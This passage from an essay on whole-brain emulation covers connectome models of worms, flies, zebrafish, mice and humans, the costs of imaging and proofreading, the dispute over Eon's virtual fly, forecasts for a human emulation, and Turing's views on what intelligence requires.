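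Some features of a network's activity barely depend on its exact wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared the fly larva's wiring with alternatives that had the same numbers and strengths of connections. Almost all of them amplified signals to the same overall degree as the real wiring, but where a particular input travelled depended on the exact wiring.

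Comparisons between real and shuffled wiring are easy to bias. Modellers have to supply properties that a connectome leaves out, such as how readily each neuron fires. If they tune those properties until the real wiring works and then apply them to shuffled wiring, the real wiring has an unfair advantage. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examines this problem in a model of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about smells. The real wiring beat shuffled versions when all of them used properties tuned for the real one, and again when each had its own tuning. But it lost in a third comparison, where the proportions of cell subtypes were set to those implied by imaging and the model with the real wiring could not learn at all.

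The odour-seeking result may have the same weakness. If the published parameters were chosen to suit the real wiring, the rewired network could do better than 18% with parameters that suited it. On this evidence, a connectome carries much information about behaviour but does not determine it, even in a fly.

Mandelbaum reaches a similar conclusion in *Everything and More* by considering neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. These can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and can switch an entire circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can rapidly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. Two brains with the same wiring can therefore be in very different psychological states.

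This is a good argument against copying only the wiring but a weaker one for copying every molecule, because a model could represent dopamine by its concentration in each small region of tissue, as level 6 does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release has a half-life of about 100 milliseconds, a hundred times as long as a spike, so a model could update the dopamine concentration less often than the voltages. Finding out what all these chemicals do is harder, because more than 200 neuromodulators were known in 2008 and an emulation would need quantitative models of their effects on many types of neuron. If glia also process information in fine detail, the memory needed would rise at least tenfold.

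Mandelbaum also argues that whether a connectome is enough depends on one's theory of consciousness, by which he means what it feels like to have an experience. He considers three theories:

- On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it.
- On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech.
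- On the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the specific machinery of neurons, including the way they convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

Under the higher-order and workspace theories, what makes a state conscious is what it does, so a copy whose states played the right roles would be conscious whatever it was made of. If the biological theory is true, software running on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, however detailed it was.

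Block's case rests partly on an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue then picked out a row, they could report three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few. This poses a problem for theories that equate consciousness with access, though other researchers dispute his reading. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious contender, not that it is true.

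A defender of a role-based theory could say the relevant roles belong to things smaller than neurons, a position Mandelbaum calls "subneural functionalism". A conscious copy would then be possible, but it would need far more data, perhaps on every molecule. Mandelbaum thinks this would remove much of emulation's appeal, since it was supposed to spare people from needing to know so much.

Mandelbaum argues that an upload has to want to do something, even if the goal is only an artificial intelligence that behaves intelligently. Desires seem to involve feelings, so an upload without consciousness might have no motivation. In that case, even a billion uploads would get no work done.

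This argument is unconvincing. If a model reproduces the brain activity that sends a hungry person to the kitchen, the simulated body will go to the kitchen whether or not it feels hunger. The argument is stronger against a model that leaves out the chemistry of motivation, but that model would behave wrongly under any theory of consciousness.

### The case for copying molecules

The physicist Richard Jones thinks a copy would have to include much finer physical detail. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he compares the brain with a mobile phone's processor. No two processors are identical atom for atom, and nobody could simulate one at the quantum level. Engineers can still predict what a processor will do before it is manufactured, because they designed its circuits to behave the same way despite small physical differences. Like Schulman, Jones points out that nobody designed the brain.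 He sees no reason to expect a clean boundary between its signals and its physical workings, especially because the signals keep changing the tissue that carries them.

Jones argues that the basic unit of the brain's information processing is the molecule. An ion channel changes shape when the voltage across the membrane changes, and a receptor changes shape when a neurotransmitter binds to it. A protein can act as a logic gate, because the chemicals bound to it determine whether it speeds up a reaction. The products of that reaction can act on other proteins, forming a network. An amoeba has no neurons and uses such networks to find food. Neurons inherited the same machinery and added fast electrical signals over long distances. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to include the location, number and state of the relevant molecules, which would take far more computing power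 than he can foresee.

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Robin Hanson responds to a book review in which Jones raised similar doubts. He points out that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in brains, even though evolution produced them. This mostly appeals to expert judgement. A stronger reply is that scale separation doesn't require a designer. Nobody designed the air, but we can predict its pressure and temperature without following its molecules.

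A model also doesn't necessarily have to include every molecule just because molecules carry out the brain's computation. Electrons carry out the computation in a phone's processor, and Jones agrees that engineers can ignore them individually. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduce the shape and timing of spikes from the combined current through many channels. This is decent evidence of scale separation for spikes, but not for everything else a neuron does.

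Averages are less reliable where only a few molecules are involved, as may be the case at a single synapse. Jones stresses that molecular processes are inherently random. But he also says a simulation could represent this randomness with a random number generator, and an emulation does not have to reproduce the brain's exact noise.

If each molecule did matter, Jones would be right about the prospects for emulation. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at most, whereas important events in ion channels often take milliseconds or seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to help set the parameters of coarser models, not to run as part of an emulation.

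The equations for a synapse contain parameters that differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain processes information. Jones's best argument is that, without understanding the molecules, researchers would have to measure these parameters separately for every synapse. His standard is strict, since he wants a model that predicts how a particular person will behave. A model of a typical human could use typical values in many places, but it would still have to learn, so its parameters would need to change as they do in a brain.

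### Fixed connections and lasting memory

When someone learns a new colleague's name, the spikes involved soon end. The person can remember the name the next day because plasticity has changed some of their synapses. A model with fixed connections could not make such a lasting change. It could retain the name only while the relevant neurons stayed active, though short-term changes at its synapses might preserve traces for some seconds longer.

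A copy that could not form lasting new memories would resemble a patient with severe amnesia for anything new. It could still recall what the original person knew, because those memories would be in the connections it started with. It might manage short tasks, especially if its operators restarted it from the same state each time, but it could not learn a job, so it would not count as a species-generic emulation.

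The obstacle is not mainly computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that modelling the growth and loss of synapses would take little computing compared with modelling neural activity. The difficulty is finding the right rules. A widely used one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the interval Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

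Δw = A<sub>+</sub> e<sup>−Δt/τ</sup> if the sender fires first

Δw = −A<sub>−</sub> e<sup>−Δt/τ</sup> if the receiver fires first

The constants A<sub>+</sub> and A<sub>−</sub> set the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart, typically over tens of milliseconds. The rule takes little compute, but it doesn't reproduce how real synapses respond to bursts of spikes or to different firing rates. More elaborate rules include several spikes at once or model the calcium entering the cell. The basic idea of strengthening connections between neurons that fire together also needs a correction, because otherwise stronger connections cause more firing, which strengthens them further.

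To discover the true rule for how synapses change, researchers would ideally observe the same synapse before and after a change and know which signals and chemicals reached it in between. Current methods provide only part of this. Electron microscopy shows each synapse only once, because the tissue has to be dead. Recordings from individual cells usually last minutes or hours, while lasting changes take hours or days and involve complicated chains of molecular reactions. Tissue kept alive in a dish is easier to study, but it may not behave as it would in an intact brain.

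Researchers have had more success reading a synapse's present strength. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the mouse cortex that combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. If this holds across the human brain, a scan could supply many of the numbers that Jones thought researchers would have to measure one by one. The scan would provide the starting strengths, but not the rule for changing them.

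An error in the rule for how synapses change would be worse than an error in one synapse's starting strength. It would affect every synapse that uses the rule, and each round of changes would alter the activity that drives the next. A copy might therefore behave normally for an hour but become steadily less human over a month. Testing for this would take long runs and equally long comparisons with living animals.

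The detail a copy needs depends partly on how long it has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation meant to work for only a few days could probably leave out the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to have an effect. But some synapses appear or disappear within hours or days, and dendrites grow and retract over months. A copy that had to do a job for a year would need rules for those changes too.

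## How far the copying of brains has got

Nobody has emulated any animal yet, not even a worm with 302 neurons. No existing model has every component that Schons considers essential, from a wiring diagram to plasticity. Mapping has improved the most since 2008, while recording is running into physical limits in larger brains.

### From a living animal to a running model

The work starts with recording activity in a living animal. For large numbers of neurons, the usual method is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. They then film the glow through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical rates of 1 to 30 images per second, too slow to separate the individual spikes of many neurons. Electrodes record every spike, but only from the hundreds or few thousand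 neurons near the probe. A newer technique, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond to the neuron's voltage. One team used it to film 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, though the data so far come from a single fish.

The gap is much wider in mammals. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons at two images per second, or two million measurements a second. Schons's target is 200 measurements a second from each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, or 14 billion a second, 7,000 times as many. Better cameras alone won't close this gap, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down.

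After the recordings, researchers kill the animal and preserve its brain chemically. For electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Tracing the thinnest fibres requires a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At two bytes for each 10-nanometre cube, the images of a mouse brain take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes.

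Expansion microscopy, an alternative to electron microscopy, enlarges the brain tissue itself. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart. If the tissue grows twentyfold in every direction, structures 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, so the microscope can distinguish them. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, such as receptors, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

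One team expanded mouse cortex sixteenfold and imaged a million cubic micrometres, a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, in 6.5 hours. That is fast, but at the same rate, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope over 300 years, or about 70 microscopes five years.

Software then traces each neuron through the images. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of Google's methods, the flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. Such programs mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two neurons into one. People have to find and fix these errors by hand, a job called proofreading.

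Proofreading has been the slowest step by far. For FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, it took 33 person-years, or about half an hour for each of 140,000 neurons. Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches, and Schons reports that a single one can take 40 hours or more to proofread. At 40 hours each, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

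Two recent developments should reduce the amount of human proofreading needed. Google's PATHFINDER uses a neural network, trained on neurons that people have checked, to judge whether a proposed join looks like a real neuron. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave more than 17,000 person-years of work for the mouse brain. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of 18 proteins. This combination works as a barcode that lets software match fragments of the same neuron across a gap. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with single-colour labelling.

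In the last steps, modellers adjust the model's parameters until its activity matches some of the recordings, check it against the rest, and put it in control of a simulated body. Good data are rare because the recordings and the wiring should ideally come from the same animal.

### What a wiring map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, which is more than a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year and more than any government will pay for one map.

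The true figure could be higher still, because Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and the great majority of those are tiny cells with few inputs, which should be cheaper to trace. Schons calculates that to keep a project to a billion dollars, the cost per neuron must fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

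The price would have to fall 10,000-fold to get from $100 to one cent. Between the worm map of 1986 and the recent zebrafish work, it fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would take almost 70 more years to reach one cent, and about 50 to reach the 12 cents that a $10 billion project could afford.

Automatic proofreading could speed this up considerably. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. If software did all the proofreading, the remaining imaging cost would be about $3 or $4 per neuron, below the $10 target. A mouse map is starting to look affordable, and Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce one in about five years for $100 million.

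A human map would remain very expensive even if proofreading were free. Schons estimates that the first one would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, by multiplying the cost for a mouse by 1,000. That multiplier is close to the ratio of neurons in the two brains. But microscopes have to image the brain's whole volume, which is nearly 3,000 times larger in a human than in a mouse, so the estimate looks low. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a calculation that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

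### How much of each brain researchers have mapped and recorded

The table gives the position for the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues review, with the fly updated from Januszewski and Jain.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, with about ten datasets | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second |
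| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for a male and a female | Single cells in roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 with a single probe |

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the first map of a worm's nervous system in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had too little memory for the job, at 64 kilobytes, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. The map combined sections from several worms, which matters more than people once thought because later maps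 show that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

Forty years on, there is still no worm emulation, and critics often cite this as evidence against whole-brain emulation. Schons blames the difficulty of recording, because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Computing power is not the reason. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

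This is a fair explanation for the missing recordings, but a wiring map also leaves out some of the signals between the worm's neurons. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no model that includes them.

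OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a model worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the muscles but get no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, dividing each into many small compartments, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons are connected to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The modellers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned parameters to the others by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings from live worms. The model zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real worm does.

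BAAIWorm is the most complete worm model so far, though it has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and performs only one behaviour. The modellers chose its synaptic strengths to reproduce the worm's activity, rather than taking them from a scan, so the model's activity matches the worm's partly by design.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without trying to model the biology. The networks predicted activity reasonably well for up to about 20 seconds. The error shrank steadily with more data. Extrapolating the trend suggests that predicting 180 time steps instead of 20 would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

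### Zebrafish and flies

The larval zebrafish is the easiest vertebrate to record because it is transparent. Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons puts the cost at over $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of the combined data is now public, while the fully proofread map is still to come. The combined data may offer the best opportunity so far to test how well wiring predicts activity across an entire brain.

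In a partial test, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the zebrafish brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the number of synapses between them. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

The complete map of the fruit fly's brain, FlyWire, contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model in 2024. They gave every neuron the same simple integrate-and-fire equation. Each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain, with a positive or negative sign depending on the neurotransmitter. They used a known feeding circuit to set the constant, choosing it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second,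 a motor neuron that extends the proboscis fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The rest of the model came from the map of the fly's brain or from published measurements. Shiu and colleagues then activated simulated taste neurons, or the simulated neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and observed which other neurons responded. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. One new finding was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

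This is the best evidence yet that a wiring map can yield a useful model, because the model has only one adjustable number, which leaves little room to tune it to the right answers. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. The model's neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model's connections are also fixed, so it cannot learn. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that wiring determines function more in flies than in the mammalian cortex, where much of the function depends on learning. The same method might therefore do much worse on a mouse.

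FlyWire covers only the brain. In September 2026 *Cell* published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest map so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings. Modellers can now use this mapped route from brain to body, which they previously had to invent.

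Within days people were posting videos of the map apparently playing the video games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a complete loop from the senses to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber had been trained so heavily on one song that it barely used its visual input and couldn't play other songs. In other projects, a flexible trained program was added to the connectome and produced most of the behavior.

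### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly moving around a virtual world. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that an emulation of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses was controlling the fly's body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

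Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, describing the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. It also acknowledges how much the project depends on published research, including the fly connectome and earlier models based on it. The body came from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's anatomy.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to how Eon connected the brain to the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error until it earns a high reward, in this case for walking like a fly. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said a random network attached to the body this way might also make it walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* questions how the brain could have controlled the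 legs, since Eon's model appeared to have no nerve cord.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington tested the objection by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. The researchers kept the worm's wiring and used reinforcement learning to train only the network that translated its activity into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the combined model learned to walk on six.

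That result shows that a walking fly is no evidence of a working fly brain if a trained network sits between the brain and the legs, though it doesn't prove that Eon's connectome contributed nothing. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should check whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour. The untrained odour-seeking network described in the last section easily beat such a control, so it is better evidence than Eon's video, although the comparison may have favoured the real wiring.

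People at Eon have conceded much of this. Shiu, who led the 2024 fly model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who supports uploading, wrote that he had advised the company not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for agreed criteria for success, without which a company can call almost any moving animation an upload.

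### The mouse, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes, which produced over a petabyte of data. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had proofread more than 1,700 of the axons, a little over 1%. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

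Modellers began simulating rodent cortex long before such maps existed. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed simulation of rat cortex, and in a 2009 talk he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. The European Union then backed a larger programme under his leadership, the Human Brain Project, whose best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. It started in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

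Many neuroscientists thought the Human Brain Project's plan to simulate a human brain was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened a boycott. After mediation, the project changed its management and shifted towards shared tools and data. It had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, and EBRAINS, an online platform for data and simulation. It did not produce the working simulation of a human brain that Henry Markram, its first leader, had promised.

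Blue Brain kept to its original subject and made real progress. Its largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of those in a rat's brain. The neurons come in 60 shapes and are connected by 14.2 billion synapses. Each neuron is modelled as many compartments with realistic ion channels, and the synapses strengthen and weaken briefly with use. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and switching off chosen neurons reproduced the results of similar experiments in animals.

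The model's wiring, however, is an educated guess. The modellers had no connectome, so they placed computer-generated neurons in the volume, connected them wherever their branches came close, and removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised this method because it produces a brain that is only statistically realistic. Where data for the rat were missing, the team used data from mice, from animals of other ages and from other parts of the cortex. The result is a plausible piece of rat cortex rather than a copy of one from a particular rat.

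A model can also match some measurements for the wrong reasons. In 2020 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons and adjusted it to match the firing rates in recordings. The institute later found that the model did not match another property of the same kind of recordings, the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex. The modellers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to fix the mismatch.

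### Models with as many neurons as a human brain

Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the human map in 2024. It covers a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, from a piece that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but the initial release included only 104 cells that experts had proofread, which took more than three and a half hours per cell.

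Yet models with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. A group in Japan simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on the K supercomputer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, and its output neurons fired at realistic rates during a simulated eye reflex. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a larger model, the Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Schons reports that the longest run covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed.

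The Fudan group had no wiring map, so they used MRI scans of one researcher's brain. The scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each containing almost two million neurons on average. The scans gave the density of neurons in each cube and the probability that one cube connects to another, and the software filled in the individual connections at random. It gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

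The group then adjusted the model until its activity matched MRI measurements of blood flow in the same brain. The correlation exceeded 0.98 in the regions that received the input and was 0.75 across the cortex. These correlations are high, but many different wirings could produce the same measurements, because blood flow changes over seconds and each measurement averages over a whole cube of tissue. The scanned researcher's knowledge and memories depended on connections that the scanner could not detect, so the model does not contain them.

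Size alone therefore does little to make a model an emulation. A model with 86 billion neurons is not a human emulation if its local wiring is random. It lacks the scan and the parts list that Sandberg and Bostrom put at the bottom of their scale of success, and nobody has shown that it can see, speak or learn. The smaller fly model is much closer to an emulation, because its connections come from a fly.

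The large runs are useful as engineering tests and show that the main difficulty is moving data. Neurons on different processors have to exchange signals constantly, and the processors spend most of their time waiting for one another. Schons estimates that a human-sized model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 modern GPUs and would still have these delays, while a mouse-sized one would need about 20.

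### When a human emulation might arrive

Sandberg's 2014 estimate gave even odds of a human emulation by 2064. Schons's more recent forecast is somewhat earlier and comes with a budget. It has three stages:

- an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years, for an investment of around $100 million
- a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion
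- a first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars

The later stages depend on success with the first. Schons says that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A human emulation would then arrive sometime between the late 2040s and the end of the century, a range that includes Sandberg's date.

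The human budget still looks optimistic. By Schons's own estimate, the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than the tens of billions budgeted for the entire emulation. The forecast therefore assumes that imaging will become much cheaper over the next two decades. That could well happen, but Schons gives no specific reason to expect it in that time.

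Newer statements mostly repeat these numbers. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for the human. It was summarising work by Schons and co-authors, one of whom is on its staff, so this is not independent confirmation. In September, Januszewski and Jain wrote only that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

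The first stage will be the most informative, and it is close enough to check. If researchers have a complete map of a fly's or fish's brain and recordings from the same animal, but still cannot predict what it will do, the forecasts for mice and humans will have to move back a long way. Markram's ten-year forecast has already been missed, having run out in 2019.

AI might speed up the copying of brains. It already does most of the tracing. Proofreading once seemed a hopeless obstacle, but thanks to AI, many experts now expect it to stop being one soon. Schons doubts that such gains will carry over to the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. Chemical reactions limit how fast tissue can be preserved, stained and expanded, and animals have to grow up before anyone can record their brain activity. AI also cannot recover activity that nobody recorded,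 though it might learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, an ability that a human emulation will require.

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic rather than a copy of any individual, because researchers will have to pool data from many people to get enough.

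## The argument that much of the human mind is not needed for intelligence

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by taking a whole man and replacing all his parts with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and an "electronic brain". He thought this was probably the "sure" way to do it, but rejected it as "altogether too slow and impracticable". With the technology of the time, the machine would have been enormous, even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have had to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing considered a serious danger to the public, and it would still have had no contact with food, sex or sport.

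This was not quite a proposal for emulation, because each new part only had to do the same job as the original, and nobody would have scanned a brain. In the same passage, Turing objected to copying the nervous system itself. He wrote that engineers could make fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but that there was very little point, as it would be like putting a lot of work into cars that walked on legs when wheels were available. He believed electronic circuits already had the essential properties of nerves, since they could store information and carry it from place to place.

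Turing preferred to build a "brain" with little or no body, and at most the organs of sight, speech and hearing. He suggested having it work on games, translation, cryptography, mathematics and the learning of languages. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these but probably not feasible, because it seemed to depend too much on the senses and on moving around. AI systems have since learned languages from text alone, so his proposal was more feasible than he thought.

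In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing guessed how much of the brain was needed for intelligence. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing favoured the lower end, and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of the rest held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits to pass for a human in typed conversation, at least with a blind questioner. This now looks too low. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each come to about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. This is twice Turing's figure, yet the model soon becomes incoherent in conversation. Better training might improve a model with the same number of bits, but probably not enough for it to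 pass for a human.

### What a builder might leave out

A builder who agreed with Turing could leave out the upkeep of living cells, the brain functions that serve the body, or human traits such as fear, boredom and status-seeking. The argument for each omission is different, and "intelligence" means something different in each, though people who think copying is unnecessary often mention the three together.

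Cell upkeep is the easiest part of the brain's work to leave out. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that neurons are living cells, with DNA and specialised structures. They have to make proteins, generate energy and repair themselves, and a computer program needs to do none of this. Robin Hanson argues in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a model of a brain cell must take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out, but can skip most of the machinery that lets cells reproduce and defend themselves. This holds even if "intelligence" means everything the original brain does. If the model's signals stay the same without the upkeep, it is still an emulation, so supporters of emulation can accept this omission too.

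However, some of the brain's upkeep is also part of how it learns. Neurons need new proteins both to repair themselves and to make lasting changes to synapses, and animals given drugs that block protein production often fail to form long-term memories. A model could leave out protein production only if it had some other rule for how proteins affect memory. Similarly, the sleeping brain both clears away waste and consolidates memories, so an emulation might still need to sleep even though it would have no waste to clear.

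Many brain functions serve the body. The brain assesses hunger partly from gut signals, sets the daily rhythm of almost every cell, and regulates temperature, blood pressure, inflammation and heartbeat. Turing thought that definite circuits controlled breathing, sneezing and the reflexes, but that much of the cortex was an "unorganised machine" at birth, which education later organised. People who want to leave out the bodily functions use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, reason and do intellectual work. An emulation built for such work would not need to control breathing if it had no lungs.

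Leaving out the centres for breathing, temperature and hunger would cut the number of neurons by about 1% at most, because these centres are among the roughly one billion neurons outside the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Some of the same small regions also keep the rest of the brain working. A tiny injury in the brainstem can put a person into a coma. The hypothalamus helps regulate appetite, but it also contains a group of cells that keeps people awake, and people who lose these cells develop narcolepsy.

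Human traits are the most contentious thing to leave out. On a common evolutionary account, fear kept our ancestors away from predators, boredom drove them to explore, and high status brought them allies and mates. In this argument, "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems and reach goals, whatever the goals are. A machine that proves theorems does not need to avoid predators or attract a mate. A copy without fear would behave differently from the original, so it would no longer be an emulation, but it might still be a good AI.

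People said that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing replied that any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic, but he added that the inability mattered because it contributed to others, such as the difficulty of real friendliness between people and machines. This complicates the argument, because traits that look useless on their own may support abilities that people value.

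### People with large parts of the brain missing

If a brain contains a lot that intelligence doesn't need, some people should be able to think well without large parts of it. The cerebellum looks like the best candidate because it holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people have grown up without one. Doctors in China found one such case when a 24-year-old woman came to them after a month of nausea and vomiting. Her scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. Live Science's *Extraordinary Brain* described her life until then as normal.

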